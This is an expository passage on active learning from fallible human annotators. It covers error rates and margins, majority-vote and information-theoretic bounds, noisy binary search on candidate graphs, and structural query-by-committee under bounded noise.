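# Learning from a human expert who is sometimes wrong: noise assumptions in active learning from feedback

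## What a noisy expert is, and what one answer is worth

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program selects the questions that a human will answer. It is usually used because photographs, sentences and records are plentiful but people have limited time to judge them. A program that picks informative examples can often learn from far fewer answers than one that takes examples at random. Real people tire, guess and misread the question, though the simplest theory assumes they are always right. How much a program can infer from their answers, and how many answers it needs, depend on its assumptions about their mistakes.

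### Learner, expert, target and question

The *learner* is the program. The *expert* is the person who answers its questions, whether a trained zoologist or an anonymous online worker. The *target* is what the learner is meant to find, such as a classifier, a ranking or a grouping.

Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, point out that animals can be grouped by biological descent, by habitat or by how cute they are, and that no program can guess which grouping a user wants. The grouping the user wants is the target, and an answer is wrong when it disagrees with the target. For example, "Dolphin and shark belong together" is right if the user wants to group animals by habitat, but wrong if the user wants to group them by descent.

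The learner finds the target by asking about pairs, such as whether zebra and giraffe belong together. Each of these is an *atomic question*, the smallest unit on which the expert gives feedback. The answers to all the atomic questions fully determine the target. In other tasks, the atomic question may be what label one photograph should have, or which of two items is better. Small questions are also easier for people to answer. AIhub's *Crowdsourced clustering via active querying* (2024) gives the example of dog breeds, where naming a breed takes expertise but judging whether two dogs are of the same breed is much easier.

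A *query* is what the learner shows the expert in one round, and it may contain many atomic questions. Dasgupta and Tosh imagine a learner that displays the grouping {zebra, giraffe, dolphin}, {whale, seal} and asks whether it looks right. Five animals make ten pairs, so this query contains ten atomic questions, one for each pair. The expert might reply only that dolphin and whale must go together. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, describe a similar exchange about family trees of species. There, each atomic question concerns three species, so a display of six species contains twenty atomic questions, and an expert who accepts the display confirms all twenty answers. Their expert makes no mistakes, but under the same rule a careless expert who accepted a flawed display would confirm its wrong answers along with the right ones. It is therefore cleaner to count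 errors by atomic question than by query. Dasgupta and Tosh do so, and they let the chance of an error depend on the query, since the other animals displayed may help or mislead the expert.

A *passive* learner fixes its questions in advance, while an *active* learner chooses each question based on the answers so far. In *Crowdsourced Clustering via Active Querying*, Chen, Vinayak and Hassibi (2023) tested both kinds on 125 photographs of birds from 20 species. A passive learner asks about all 7,750 pairs of photographs or a random subset of them. Their active learner takes one unsorted photograph at a time and compares it with a single member of each group found so far. If the expert never made mistakes, this would take at most 125 × 20 = 2,500 questions.

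### Error rate and margin

The *error rate*, η, is the probability that the expert's answer to an atomic question is wrong. It can be high even among willing, instructed people. For *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) had 20 student assistants identify animals in about 10,500 photographs, choosing among 15 species that fall into four groups of look-alikes. About 67% of more than 52,000 answers were right, so the average error rate was about 0.33. Across seven earlier datasets they list for comparison, accuracy ranged from 56% for the genre of a piece of music to 94.9% for everyday objects.

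An error rate of 0.44 would make a yes/no answer nearly useless. But the music task had ten genres, and someone who picks the right one 56% of the time gives the learner a good deal of information. An answer's usefulness depends on the *margin*, written λ, which is the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. For a yes/no question with error rate η, these probabilities are 1 − η and η, so λ = 1 − 2η.

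With more than two possible answers, an expert with a lower error rate can have a smaller margin. Dasgupta and Tosh give an example with eleven possible answers, where the expert picks the right one with probability 0.10 and each of the others with probability 0.09. This expert is wrong 90% of the time, but the margin is 0.01, so with enough independent answers the right one would be the most frequent. An expert choosing among three answers might instead give the right one 45% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and the other 5%. This expert errs much less often, but the margin is −0.05, so more answers only make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. Errors concentrated on one wrong answer are therefore more dangerous than scattered ones, and in the animal photographs of Herde and colleagues, the confusions fell mainly within the groups of look-alikes.

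The "0-1 noise condition" requires the margin to stay above some fixed positive value on every atomic question. Its name comes from the 0-1 loss, the simplest loss function, or rule for scoring predictions. The loss is 0 if the prediction matches the answer and 1 if it does not, with no partial credit. A learner scored against the expert's yes/no answers has an average loss of η if it predicts the truth and 1 − η if it predicts the opposite. The difference, 1 − 2η, is the margin λ, so the margin measures how much a false belief increases the average 0-1 loss.

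### The price of asking again

The obvious remedy for an unreliable answer is to ask the question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose m answers to the same yes/no question are independent, and each is wrong with probability η < 1/2. On average, ηm of them are wrong. The majority vote can fail only if at least m/2 answers are wrong, so the number of errors must exceed its average by at least m(1/2 − η).

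Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such an excess. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, applied to m independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/m). Putting t = m(1/2 − η) yields

P(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2m(1/2 − η)²) = exp(−mλ²/2).

Let δ be the probability of failure the learner will tolerate. Solving for m gives m ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/λ². For 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the learner needs 15 answers at η = 0.1, 58 at η = 0.3 and 231 at η = 0.4. Halving the margin λ quadruples the number of answers needed.

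These counts are guaranteed to suffice, but they are higher than necessary. An exact binomial calculation gives 5 answers at η = 0.1 and 31 at η = 0.3. The exact counts still grow as 1/λ² as the margin shrinks, so a learner whose expert is close to guessing still needs many answers.

A learner with many questions needs somewhat more answers to each, because every majority must be right. With twenty questions and a total failure probability of δ = 0.01 shared equally among them, Hoeffding's count at η = 0.1 rises from 15 to 24 answers per question, or 480 in all. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analysed this method for a learner that would need n₀ questions if the expert were never wrong, and found that the total grows in proportion to n₀ log(n₀/δ)/(1/2 − η)². Nowak conjectured that no method based on repeating questions can avoid the extra logarithmic factor.

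All of this assumes that people's errors are independent, which may be false. When Chen and colleagues put every bird pair to one online worker, 15.6% of the answers were wrong. If errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority of three would be wrong about 6.5% of the time. But when they put 5,054 randomly chosen pairs to three workers each, the majority was wrong on 18.4%. Mazumdar and Saha (2017), in *Clustering with Noisy Queries*, also report that majority voting sometimes increased the errors in their data from online workers. *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing* (2018) includes a set of 108 bird images that 39 people each labelled yes or no, and the majority was wrong on 24% of them.

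Repeating a question helped more in other experiments. In the look-alike study, majorities of about five people were right on 80.7% of the photographs, against 67% for single answers. Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which the learner kept asking new workers about a pair until the answer was statistically settled. This took 12.34 answers on average, and only 1.69% of pairs came out wrong. That learner asked about different pairs, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 18.4%. The cases where repetition failed would make sense if part of the noise is persistent, meaning that the same question tends to get the same mistake however often the learner asks it.

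### Why one half is the dividing line

At η = 1/2 the bound equals exp(0) = 1 for every m, so it is uninformative. A better bound would not help, because an expert who is wrong half the time says "yes" with probability 1/2 whether or not zebra and giraffe belong together. Each sequence of answers then has the same probability in both cases, so no calculation can determine which case holds. Chen and colleagues build their method on the observation that deciding whether two items belong together amounts to deciding whether the chance of a "yes" is above or below one half.

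When the error rate η rises above one half, the expert's answers become informative again. If an expert is known to be wrong 90% of the time on yes/no questions, the learner can reverse each answer and treat the person as an expert with η = 0.1. But the learner can't always detect such a high error rate from the answers alone. Suppose each animal gets one of two labels, and any assignment of labels could be the target. Then answers from an expert with η = 0.9 look exactly like answers from an expert with η = 0.1 whose target has every label swapped. A few questions with known answers would distinguish the two cases.

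In grouping tasks, a learner can detect an expert who reverses every answer without knowing any correct answers. If zebra and giraffe belong in one group and whale in another, such an expert says that zebra and whale belong together, that giraffe and whale belong together, and that zebra and giraffe do not. No grouping fits all three answers, so the learner can tell that they are reversed. This check fails if all the animals share one group or each has its own, because reversing the correct answers for one case gives the correct answers for the other. Reversing the answers also doesn't help with an expert who is mostly right on some questions and mostly wrong on others, because the learner would have to know which questions are which.

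### How much information an answer carries

Repetition gives one measure of what an answer is worth. Information theory gives another, in bits, where one bit is what a perfectly reliable yes/no answer conveys when both answers were equally probable beforehand. An answer with error rate η conveys at most 1 − H(η) bits, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty about whether this particular answer is one of the wrong ones. The formula comes from the study of communication lines. A line that flips each transmitted bit with probability η can carry 1 − H(η) bits per use, and the expert is such a line between the target and the learner. At η = 0.1 the value is about 0.53, so an expert who errs one time in ten delivers roughly half of what a faultless one would.

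| Error rate η | Margin λ | Bits per answer, at most | Answers for 99% confidence in one majority (Hoeffding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.029 | 231 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 922 |

When η is close to one half, 1 − H(η) is approximately 0.72λ², so this measure also scales with the square of the margin. The formula is symmetric about one half, which is consistent with reversing the answers of an expert who is wrong more than half the time.

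The number of bits in each answer determines how many answers a whole search needs. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), finding one item among n by yes/no questions with independent errors takes about log₂ n/(1 − H(η)) answers on average when n is large, and no method can do substantially better if its chance of failure is to approach zero. With a million candidates, a faultless expert must give 20 answers. At η = 0.1 the formula gives about 38, before smaller terms that matter at this size. Repeating each of the 20 questions takes 480 answers by Hoeffding's bound, or 220 by the exact binomial calculation. Many of those answers are to questions that are already nearly settled.

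An answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and many questions yield less. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) notes that, for this kind of channel, the maximum occurs when "yes" and "no" are equally probable beforehand. If the learner picks two bird photographs at random from twenty equally common species, the chance that they show the same species is about one in twenty. The learner can already guess "no", so an answer with η = 0.1 carries only about 0.12 bits. A learner that can find questions on which it is close to fifty-fifty gets more than four times as much information from the same expert, which is the basic argument for active learning.

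### Four views of the errors

The sums above used one number η for every question. Herde and colleagues call the assumption that a person performs equally well on all items unrealistic, because some items are harder than others. Researchers have put four main assumptions in its place or kept it for convenience:

1. Errors are independent coin flips, with the same η on every question.
2. The error rate may differ from question to question in any way at all, provided it stays below a fixed bound that is itself below one half.
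3. Errors become more likely as the question gets harder, and the rate may approach one half where the right answer is barely better than the wrong one.
4. Errors follow no chance law, and the only limit is on the share of questions that they affect.

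## The first view: errors are independent coin flips

The simplest assumption is that the expert answers every question correctly with the same probability p = 1 − η, and that mistakes are independent of one another. The learner knows p, which is above one half. This is a fair description of slips such as misclicks or lapses of attention, which can happen as easily on easy questions as on hard ones, but a poor one of misunderstandings. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, called this model the simplest type of "white" label noise and noted that it had become a common choice in machine learning experiments.

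The best argument for the assumption is that researchers know almost exactly how many questions a learner needs under it, and that one method comes close to that number for classifiers, rankings and groupings. The assumption is also weaker than its name suggests. Chance determines when the expert errs, but the wrong answers can be anything, including the ones that would mislead the learner most.

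### Liars, measurements and noisy labels

The mathematics began with a parlour game in which one player thinks of a number and the other tries to find it by asking yes/no questions, but some of the answers may be lies. Beluhov (2016), in *Renyi-Ulam Games and Forbidden Substrings*, traces the game to Alfréd Rényi in 1961 and to Stanisław Ulam, who rediscovered and popularised it in 1976. In Ulam's version, which *Propositional dynamic logic for searching games with errors* (2014) reproduces, the number lies between one and one million. One million is just under 2²⁰, so twenty questions are enough if every answer is true.

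If the player may lie once, the questioner needs 25 questions. Pelc proved this result, and *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a simple proof. Twenty-four questions are too few because each number can then produce 25 different series of answers, one with no lie and 24 with a lie in one place. A million numbers would need 25 million distinct series, but 24 yes/no answers can form only about 16.8 million. The obvious precaution of asking each of the twenty questions twice, and a third time if the answers differ, takes up to 41 questions.

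Assuming a fixed number of lies suits a short game, but an expert who labels photographs all week will make more mistakes the longer the work goes on. We could limit the share of lies instead, but *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Kempe and Singhal, 2015) recounts a result by Dhagat and colleagues that the search becomes impossible once a third of the answers may be lies, if the liar can choose which ones. If each answer is instead wrong independently with the same probability, the search works whenever that probability is below one half.

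Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974), in *An Interval Estimation Problem for Controlled Observations*, treated errors as random. They sought to locate an unknown point between 0 and 1 through a series of measurements, each giving a noisy indication of which side the point lies on. Their method's probability of failure shrinks at a rate that meets the random coding bound, a benchmark from communication theory. In *On One Problem of Observation Control* (1975), they let each question name an interval, with a fixed probability that the answer was wrong. They found a strategy that is the best possible in the limit for a learner that decides as it goes when to stop. Locating a point in this way is the same task as learning a classifier that answers "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it, so the method is also an early form of active learning.

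In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) applied the same coin-flip model to a passive learner, which receives randomly drawn examples, each with a yes/no label. Each label is independently reversed with probability η. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching luggage but sometimes overlooks a stash. This model is usually called random classification noise.

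No rule will fit all the labels, so their learner picks the one that disagrees with the fewest. Suppose a rule is wrong on a share d of the examples. It disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which has probability

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. For every other rule, that share is higher by d times the margin λ. At η = 0.3, a rule that is wrong on 10% of the examples disagrees with 34% of the labels, against 30% for the true rule. With N candidate rules and an error tolerance of ε, 2 ln(2N/δ)/(ε²λ²) examples are enough to tell them apart. For 1,024 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 3,822 examples at η = 0.1, while 116 are enough if the labels are always right.

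Angluin and Laird contrast this with a harsher model, in which an adversary sometimes chooses both the example and its label. Kearns and Li had shown that learning then fails for a very wide class of problems once the adversary's share of the examples reaches ε. The adversary can cancel the evidence from the rare examples that distinguish the true rule from a nearly correct one. This tactic fails against a learner that chooses its own questions, because the learner can keep asking about those examples. If each answer is right with probability above one half, the majority of the answers will eventually be correct.

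### Searching a graph of candidates

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) represents all these searches as searches on a graph with N nodes. Each node is a candidate for the target, which may be a number, a classifier, a ranking or a grouping. In each round the learner proposes a candidate, and the expert either accepts it or corrects one mistake in it. An edge leads from one candidate to another if a single correction could turn the first into the second. Edges may have different lengths.

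They call this "interactive" rather than active learning because the learner can only propose whole candidates, not ask direct questions. In their framework, p is the probability that the whole reply is correct, however many atomic questions the proposal contains.

The one requirement on the graph is that every correct correction lies on a shortest path from the proposal to the target. The expert does not need to know that the graph exists. Whoever applies the method has to find a graph that meets this requirement, and for some kinds of feedback none exists.

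Every candidate starts with weight 1, and each round has three steps:

1. The learner proposes a candidate near the median of the graph, which is the node with the smallest total distance to all candidates, counting each in proportion to its weight.
2. The expert accepts the proposal or corrects it.
3. The learner multiplies the weight of every candidate consistent with the reply by p, and the weight of every other candidate by 1 − p.

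A correction is consistent with every candidate that a shortest path from the proposal reaches by passing through or ending at the correction. An acceptance is consistent only with the proposal.

The median matters because no correction to it can be consistent with more than half of the total weight. If one were, moving along the corresponding edge, of length w, would bring the learner closer by w to more than half of the weight and take it at most w farther from the rest. The total weighted distance would fall, so the starting node could not have been the median. This argument needs edges that run both ways. In a graph with one-way edges, a good proposal may still exist, but showing that it does requires a separate proof.

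In a search for a number from 1 to 1,024 with p = 0.9, the graph is a line and the learner starts by proposing 512. If the expert replies "higher", the numbers above 512 hold 90% of the weight and the rest hold 10%. Ordinary binary search would discard the lower half and propose 768. The weighted median is about 740, which is lower because the first reply may have been wrong. If it was wrong, later replies will keep pointing downwards and draw the median back below 512. The learner doesn't have to settle one question before asking the next, because every later reply is also evidence about the earlier ones.

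### Why malicious answers do not raise the bound

The proof compares two quantities, the total weight of all candidates and the weight of the target.

Let W be the total weight before a reply and C the weight of the candidates consistent with it. The new total is

pC + (1 − p)(W − C) = (1 − p)W + (2p − 1)C.

Since C is at most W/2, the new total is at most W/2. So the total at least halves in every round, whether the reply was right or wrong, and after K rounds it is at most N/2ᴷ.

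The target's weight shrinks more slowly. A correct reply multiplies it by p and a wrong one by 1 − p at worst. Over many rounds about pK of the replies are correct, so the target's weight is about

p^(pK) · (1 − p)^((1−p)K) = 2^(−H(p)K),

where H is the binary entropy from before, with H(p) = H(η). Dividing the target's weight by the total gives a share of at least 2^((1−H(p))K)/N. This number passes 1 when K exceeds log₂N/(1 − H(p)), yet no candidate can hold more than all of the weight.

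The contradiction is resolved because the total weight does not always halve. If one candidate holds more than half of the weight, it is the median, and the expert's acceptance can leave more than half of the total. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues therefore put any such candidate on a shortlist and set its weight to zero, so that the total keeps halving. The target cannot stay off the shortlist for much longer than log₂N/(1 − H(p)) rounds, because its weight would then exceed the total. The learner runs the procedure again on the shortlist alone, which leaves a few candidates. Only then does it use majority voting, proposing each remaining candidate repeatedly and returning the one that the expert accepts at least half the time. The 2017 version leaves shortlisted candidates in play, and the total still halves on average.

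The full bound on the expected number of rounds, for a probability of failure of at most δ, is

(1 − δ) · log₂N/(1 − H(p)) + o(log N) + O(log²(1/δ)).

The last two terms are smaller than the first when N is large and δ is fixed. The factor 1 − δ comes from a trick with no practical use, in which the learner uses up nearly all of its permitted failures by sometimes guessing without asking anything. No method can improve on the leading term, even for a search along a line. The extra logarithmic factor that Nowak found for repeating every question does not appear here.

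The proof does not depend on the content of a wrong reply. A malicious expert may know the learner's method and all its weights, and may choose each wrong reply to do the most damage. When several corrections would be right, the expert may also choose the least helpful one. The total weight still halves, and the target still loses no more than a factor of 1 − p in the rounds where the reply is wrong. The expert cannot control how often those rounds occur. For the same reason, the method can cope with errors that all point to the same wrong answer. When p is above one half, the margin is at least 2p − 1 however the errors are spread.

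A "wrong" reply may be anything, and Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues point out that this includes the right answer, so the learner can no longer reverse the answers of an expert who is usually wrong. When p is one half or less, the search is hopeless.

They also found that repeating a question and taking the majority answer can fail. If a proposed ranking has twenty neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, a perfectly reliable expert who sees it three times may point to three different pairs. There is then no majority, and the learner cannot tell which replies were right. Updating the weights avoids this problem because each correction counts as evidence even if no other correction matches it.

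### The cost of finding one candidate in 1,024

With 1,024 candidates, log₂N is 10, so a perfect expert needs to answer ten questions. If each answer is correct with probability p = 0.9, 1 − H(p) is about 0.531 and the leading term, log₂N / (1 − H(p)), is about 19. At p = 0.6, it is about 344.

The alternative is to run ordinary binary search, but repeat the question at each of its ten steps enough times to rely on the majority answer. For a total failure probability of at most 0.01, the majority-vote bound requires 22 answers per step at p = 0.9, or 220 in all. At p = 0.6, it requires 346 per step, or 3,460 in all.

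Setting 19 against 220 flatters the newer method, since the 19 leaves out the smaller terms and says nothing about δ. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give bounds that allow a fairer comparison. If the learner knows in advance how probable each candidate is, and all are equally probable, the expected number of queries is at most

(log₂N + log₂(1/δ) + 1)/(1 − H(p)).

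They also derive a fixed number of queries that suffices wherever the target is.

| Queries for 1,024 candidates | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading term only | 19 | 344 |
| On average, all candidates equally probable, δ = 0.01 | 33 | 607 |
| Fixed number, any target, δ = 0.01 | 117 | 1,546 |
| Binary search with every step repeated, δ = 0.01 | 220 | 3,460 |

The last two rows are the most comparable, because both use Hoeffding's inequality to derive a fixed number of queries sufficient for success. The weighted search needs about half as many queries. Both figures are overestimates. An exact binomial calculation reduces the 220 to 90, which is fewer than 117 but still nearly three times the average of 33. The gap widens as N grows.

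### Rankings and groupings

The framework's generality is useful when the candidates are more complicated than numbers on a line. A ranking of n items, for example, is one of n! possible orders. Suppose the expert points to two neighbouring items in a proposed ranking that are the wrong way round. In the graph for this kind of feedback, an edge joins two rankings if swapping one pair of neighbouring items turns one into the other. The distance between two rankings is then the number of pairs of items that they order differently. A correct swap reduces the distance to the target by exactly one, so it lies on a shortest path there.

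With 100 items, log₂(100!) is about 525, so a perfect expert has to correct at most 525 proposals. At p = 0.9, the leading term is about 988. A learner that only applied each correction and left the rest of the ranking unchanged could need 4,950 rounds, even if the expert never erred.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe apply the same idea to search engines. Someone who skips three results and clicks on the fourth implies that the fourth should come before them. This feedback moves one item past several others, so its edge needs a length equal to the number of items passed. With these lengths, the property holds and the bound is the same as before.

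The framework fails for a slightly freer kind of feedback, in which the expert may name any two items in the wrong order, however far apart. Consider the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The statements "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A" form a circle, so every possible ranking violates at least one of them. The expert can therefore answer any proposal with a statement it violates, and since each statement is consistent with two of the three rankings, the reply rules out only one. With n items, the same construction lets the expert rule out only one ranking in n. If a graph with two-way edges had the required property, there would always be a proposal that halves the candidates, so no such graph can have the property here. This is a limit of the framework, not of the task, because without noise another algorithm learns a ranking from such replies in a number of rounds proportional to n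 log n.

For groupings, the expert may ask the learner to merge two groups or to split one, without saying how to split it. If the learner proposes {zebra, giraffe, dolphin}, {whale, seal}, the expert might reply only that the first group should be split. The graph represents this as a step to the grouping in which zebra, giraffe and dolphin each stand alone. Splits have length 1 and merges length 2, so a shortest path first breaks up every group that mixes animals from different target groups and then reassembles the pieces. The edges run one way, but Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that there is always a proposal for which every possible correction is consistent with at most half of the weight. To find it, the learner starts with every item alone and merges two groups whenever more than half of the weight lies on groupings that keep them together.

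The result is disappointing when any grouping is possible. Five animals can be grouped in 52 ways, so the bound with a perfect expert is log₂52, or about 5.7 rounds. A learner that starts with each animal alone and merges groups as told needs at most four corrections from the same expert. The method is more useful when the learner can rule out most groupings beforehand. For example, 100 dated events can be divided into five successive periods in about 3.8 million ways. The bound is then 22 rounds with a perfect expert, and the leading term rises to 41 at p = 0.9. Merging the events one step at a time takes 95 rounds.

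All these figures count only the expert's replies, not the learner's own computation, which can be very large. No computer can store a weight for each of 100! rankings, but the learner can instead draw random candidates in proportion to their weights and use them to estimate the median. When a perfect expert corrects the rankings, a known algorithm can draw these samples efficiently. For an expert who makes errors, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe proved that efficient sampling is impossible for some values of p, assuming a standard conjecture about computation. Those values are so close to 1 that the expert would hardly ever be wrong, and their paper left the question open for ordinary values such as 0.9.

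Using an estimated median also weakens the guarantee, especially when the expert is close to guessing (p near 0.5). Let β be the largest share of the weight that can be consistent with any one correction, which is at most 0.5 at the true median. The denominator 1 − H(p) becomes log₂(1/τ) − H(p), where τ = βp + (1 − β)(1 − p). If β rises to 0.55, the leading term for 1,024 candidates goes from 19 to 24 at p = 0.9, and from 344 to more than 20,000 at p = 0.6.

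### What later work has improved

Dereniowski and colleagues simplified the search and tightened the bound. On graphs, their learner needs no shortlist. They track the total weight of all candidates except the heaviest and show that it falls by half per round throughout the search. The number of extra queries needed for high confidence now grows with log(1/δ) instead of its square.

Dereniowski and colleagues also found two gaps in the proof behind Ben-Or and Hassidim's landmark 2008 algorithm for noisy binary search on a line. The more serious one is that the proof selected the questions on one side of the target and treated their answers as independent coin flips. But the learner chooses where to ask based on previous answers, so selecting questions by position also selects certain patterns of answers. Dereniowski and colleagues give an algorithm that reaches essentially the same bound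 with a sound proof. When the expert can reply only "higher" or "lower", their method still needs a second phase to choose among several remaining candidates, and they do not know whether one phase could be enough.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) approaches the problem from the other side, with a minimum that every method must pay for a search by comparisons. It has two parts. Finding the right region takes about (1 − δ)log₂N/(1 − H(η)) comparisons. On top of that, the learner must compare the item with its immediate neighbours about

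2 ln(1/δ)/((1 − 2η) ln((1 − η)/η))

times to be sure of the exact place. At η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the second part is only about 5, which for 1,024 candidates makes roughly 24 in all, before terms that vanish for large N. The guaranteed average of 33 is therefore not far from the best that anyone could hope for.

Real experts may also err more in one direction than the other. For example, an expert might wrongly answer "no" to 10% of the questions where "yes" is right, and wrongly answer "yes" to 30% of those where "no" is right. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* extends the link between search and channel capacity to such unequal error rates. This expert conveys at most about 0.30 bits per answer, slightly more than the 0.28 bits of someone who errs 20% of the time in both directions.

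In other work the target itself moves, as when a customer's taste changes while a shop is still learning it. Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning*, consider R rounds in which the target moves at most B times, each time to one of at most Δ neighbouring candidates. The expected number of wrong proposals is at most

(log₂N + B log₂Δ + R·H(B/R))/(1 − H(p)),

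and they construct cases in which no learner can do better, apart from smaller terms. With 1,024 candidates, 1,000 rounds, five moves and two neighbours each, the bound at p = 0.9 is about 114. Three quarters of it comes from the term R·H(B/R), which reflects the learner's uncertainty about when the moves happened.

All of these results assume independent errors. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (Xu, 2026) relaxes this assumption for binary search. In Xu's model, the expert may give a run of wrong answers that is predictable from the earlier pattern of errors, provided that the earlier answers were random enough to compensate. Formally, the probability of any initial sequence of right and wrong answers is at most D·pˢ, where p is the sequence's probability under independent coin flips, D is at least 1, and s lies between 0 and 1. Setting D and s to 1 gives the independent case.

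Xu's learner moves down a tree of intervals. At each step it asks each of three questions repeatedly and takes the majority answers to check that it is still in the right interval and to choose the next one. If the check fails, it backs up. If s stays a fixed distance above a threshold that depends on p, the expected number of questions remains proportional to log N, as it is for independent errors. At the threshold, the guaranteed number of questions grows with the cube of log N, and below it the analysis gives no guarantee. Xu leaves open whether the true threshold is lower.

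## The second view: any error rate is allowed below a bound

The second view lets the error rate vary in any way between questions, as long as the margin never falls below a fixed positive value. This is the 0-1 noise condition, which statisticians also call bounded noise or Massart noise. It guarantees that a learner eventually finds the target, and in one setting a more accurate result requires no extra questions.

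### The condition, and the bias it rules out

Dasgupta and Tosh state the condition for an atomic question a that the expert sees as part of a query q. There must be a number λ, above 0 and at most 1, such that

P(right answer | a, q) − P(y | a, q) ≥ λ

for every query q, every atomic question a in it and every wrong answer y. An expert who never errs has λ = 1. For yes/no questions, the condition means that no error rate exceeds (1 − λ)/2, so λ = 0.6 allows any mixture of rates between 0 and 0.2.

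For yes/no questions, this adds less to the first view than it seems to. In the graph search of Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, a "wrong" reply may also be the right answer, so their bound for p = 0.8 already covers an expert whose error rate varies between 0 and 0.2. The 0-1 condition allows more errors than the graph search when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be the most common reply, not more than half of all replies. Even the earlier expert with eleven possible answers, who is right only 10% of the time, satisfies the condition with λ = 0.01.

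An expert may therefore make many mistakes, but must not favour a particular wrong answer over the correct one on any question. Suppose the user wants to group animals by descent, and the expert says 60% of the time that dolphin and shark belong together. The margin on that pair is −0.2, so the condition fails even if the expert is right about every other pair.

A learner can sometimes find the right grouping even if the expert is usually wrong about one pair, because answers about other pairs may offset the bias. Suppose the target is {dolphin, whale, seal}, {shark, tuna}, and a rival grouping moves the dolphin in with the fish. The two groupings differ on four pairs, all of which include the dolphin. If the expert errs 60% of the time on dolphin and shark but 20% of the time on the other three pairs, and the learner asks about all four equally often, 70% of the answers favour the target.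 But if the target puts dolphin and shark each in a group of its own, a rival that joins them differs only on that pair, so no other answers offset the bias.

### Partial correction

Dasgupta and Tosh designed their method for an expert who sees a *snapshot*, a small part of the learner's current proposal, and either accepts it or fixes part of it. Dasgupta and Luby called this feedback partial correction. A larger snapshot gives the expert more context and is more likely to contain a glaring fault. Ordinary question-answering is the special case in which the snapshot contains one atomic question. The only requirement is that the target be *locally checkable*, meaning that a proposal is right exactly when every snapshot of it is right.

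Partial correction can make the noise condition harder to meet, because the condition applies to the answers the expert gives. Suppose an expert judges every displayed pair with an error rate of 20% but comments only when the learner's proposal seems wrong. If the learner's proposals for a certain pair are right 90% of the time, the expert makes a justified correction in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of displays and a mistaken one in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. About 69% of the expert's comments on the pair are then wrong, although 80% of the expert's judgements are right. The problem gets worse as the learner improves, because there are fewer real faults left to correct.

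If the expert also confirms the pairs that look right, the share of recorded answers that are right returns to 80%. The interface that Dasgupta and Tosh describe allows both corrections and confirmations. A system that records only corrections is unlikely to meet the condition.

### How the committee chooses a query

The method is *structural query-by-committee*. A structure is a classifier, a grouping, a hierarchy or anything else determined by the answers to atomic questions. The learner gives every candidate structure a probability, starting from a prior that may favour, for example, groupings whose members look alike. The prior must give the target a probability above zero, but that probability can be low.

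Each round has four steps:

1. The learner draws one structure at random, according to the current probabilities, to show to the expert.
2. It draws a possible query and two more structures, which form the committee. It accepts the query with a probability equal to the share of atomic questions on which the two structures disagree. Otherwise it draws a new query and a new committee.
3. The expert sees the part of the first structure that the query covers, and corrects or confirms at least one atomic question.
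4. For each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of every structure that disagrees with it by exp(−β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the committee consists of two groupings. The first is {zebra, giraffe, dolphin}, {whale, seal}, and the second is {zebra, giraffe}, {dolphin, whale, seal}. They disagree on the four pairs that include the dolphin and agree on the other six, so the learner accepts a query about these five animals with probability 0.4.

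The original query-by-committee method, for yes/no labels, asked for a label whenever the two classifiers disagreed. With large snapshots, that rule would keep the learner asking about minor details. A snapshot of ten animals has 45 pairs, and two groupings are likely to differ on at least one of them even when the learner has nearly found the target.

Under the new rule, the chance of choosing a query is proportional to how often the learner would have drawn it anyway, multiplied by its *uncertainty*. The uncertainty of an atomic question is the probability that two randomly drawn structures answer it differently, and the uncertainty of a query is the average over its atomic questions. Dasgupta and Tosh prove that any answer to an atomic question contradicts structures whose total probability is at least half of the question's uncertainty, so an answer to an uncertain question never contradicts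 only a few improbable structures.

As the learner grows more certain, committees disagree less often, so it rejects more queries. Once one structure has a probability of 0.99, two draws differ at most about 2% of the time, so the learner needs 50 or more tries on average to find its next query. The extra tries use computing time but none of the expert's time. For practical use, Dasgupta and Tosh suggest drawing many possible queries and choosing the one with the highest estimated uncertainty.

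### One update in numbers

The constant β sets how much the learner lowers the weight of a structure that disagrees with an answer. (It is unrelated to the share β in the graph search.) If β is infinite, one contradictory answer eliminates a structure, which is sensible only when the expert never errs. The weights in the graph search correspond to β = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives the exact Bayesian update when every answer is right with the same known probability p. Under the 0-1 condition, the error rate varies in an unknown way, so no single β gives the exact update.

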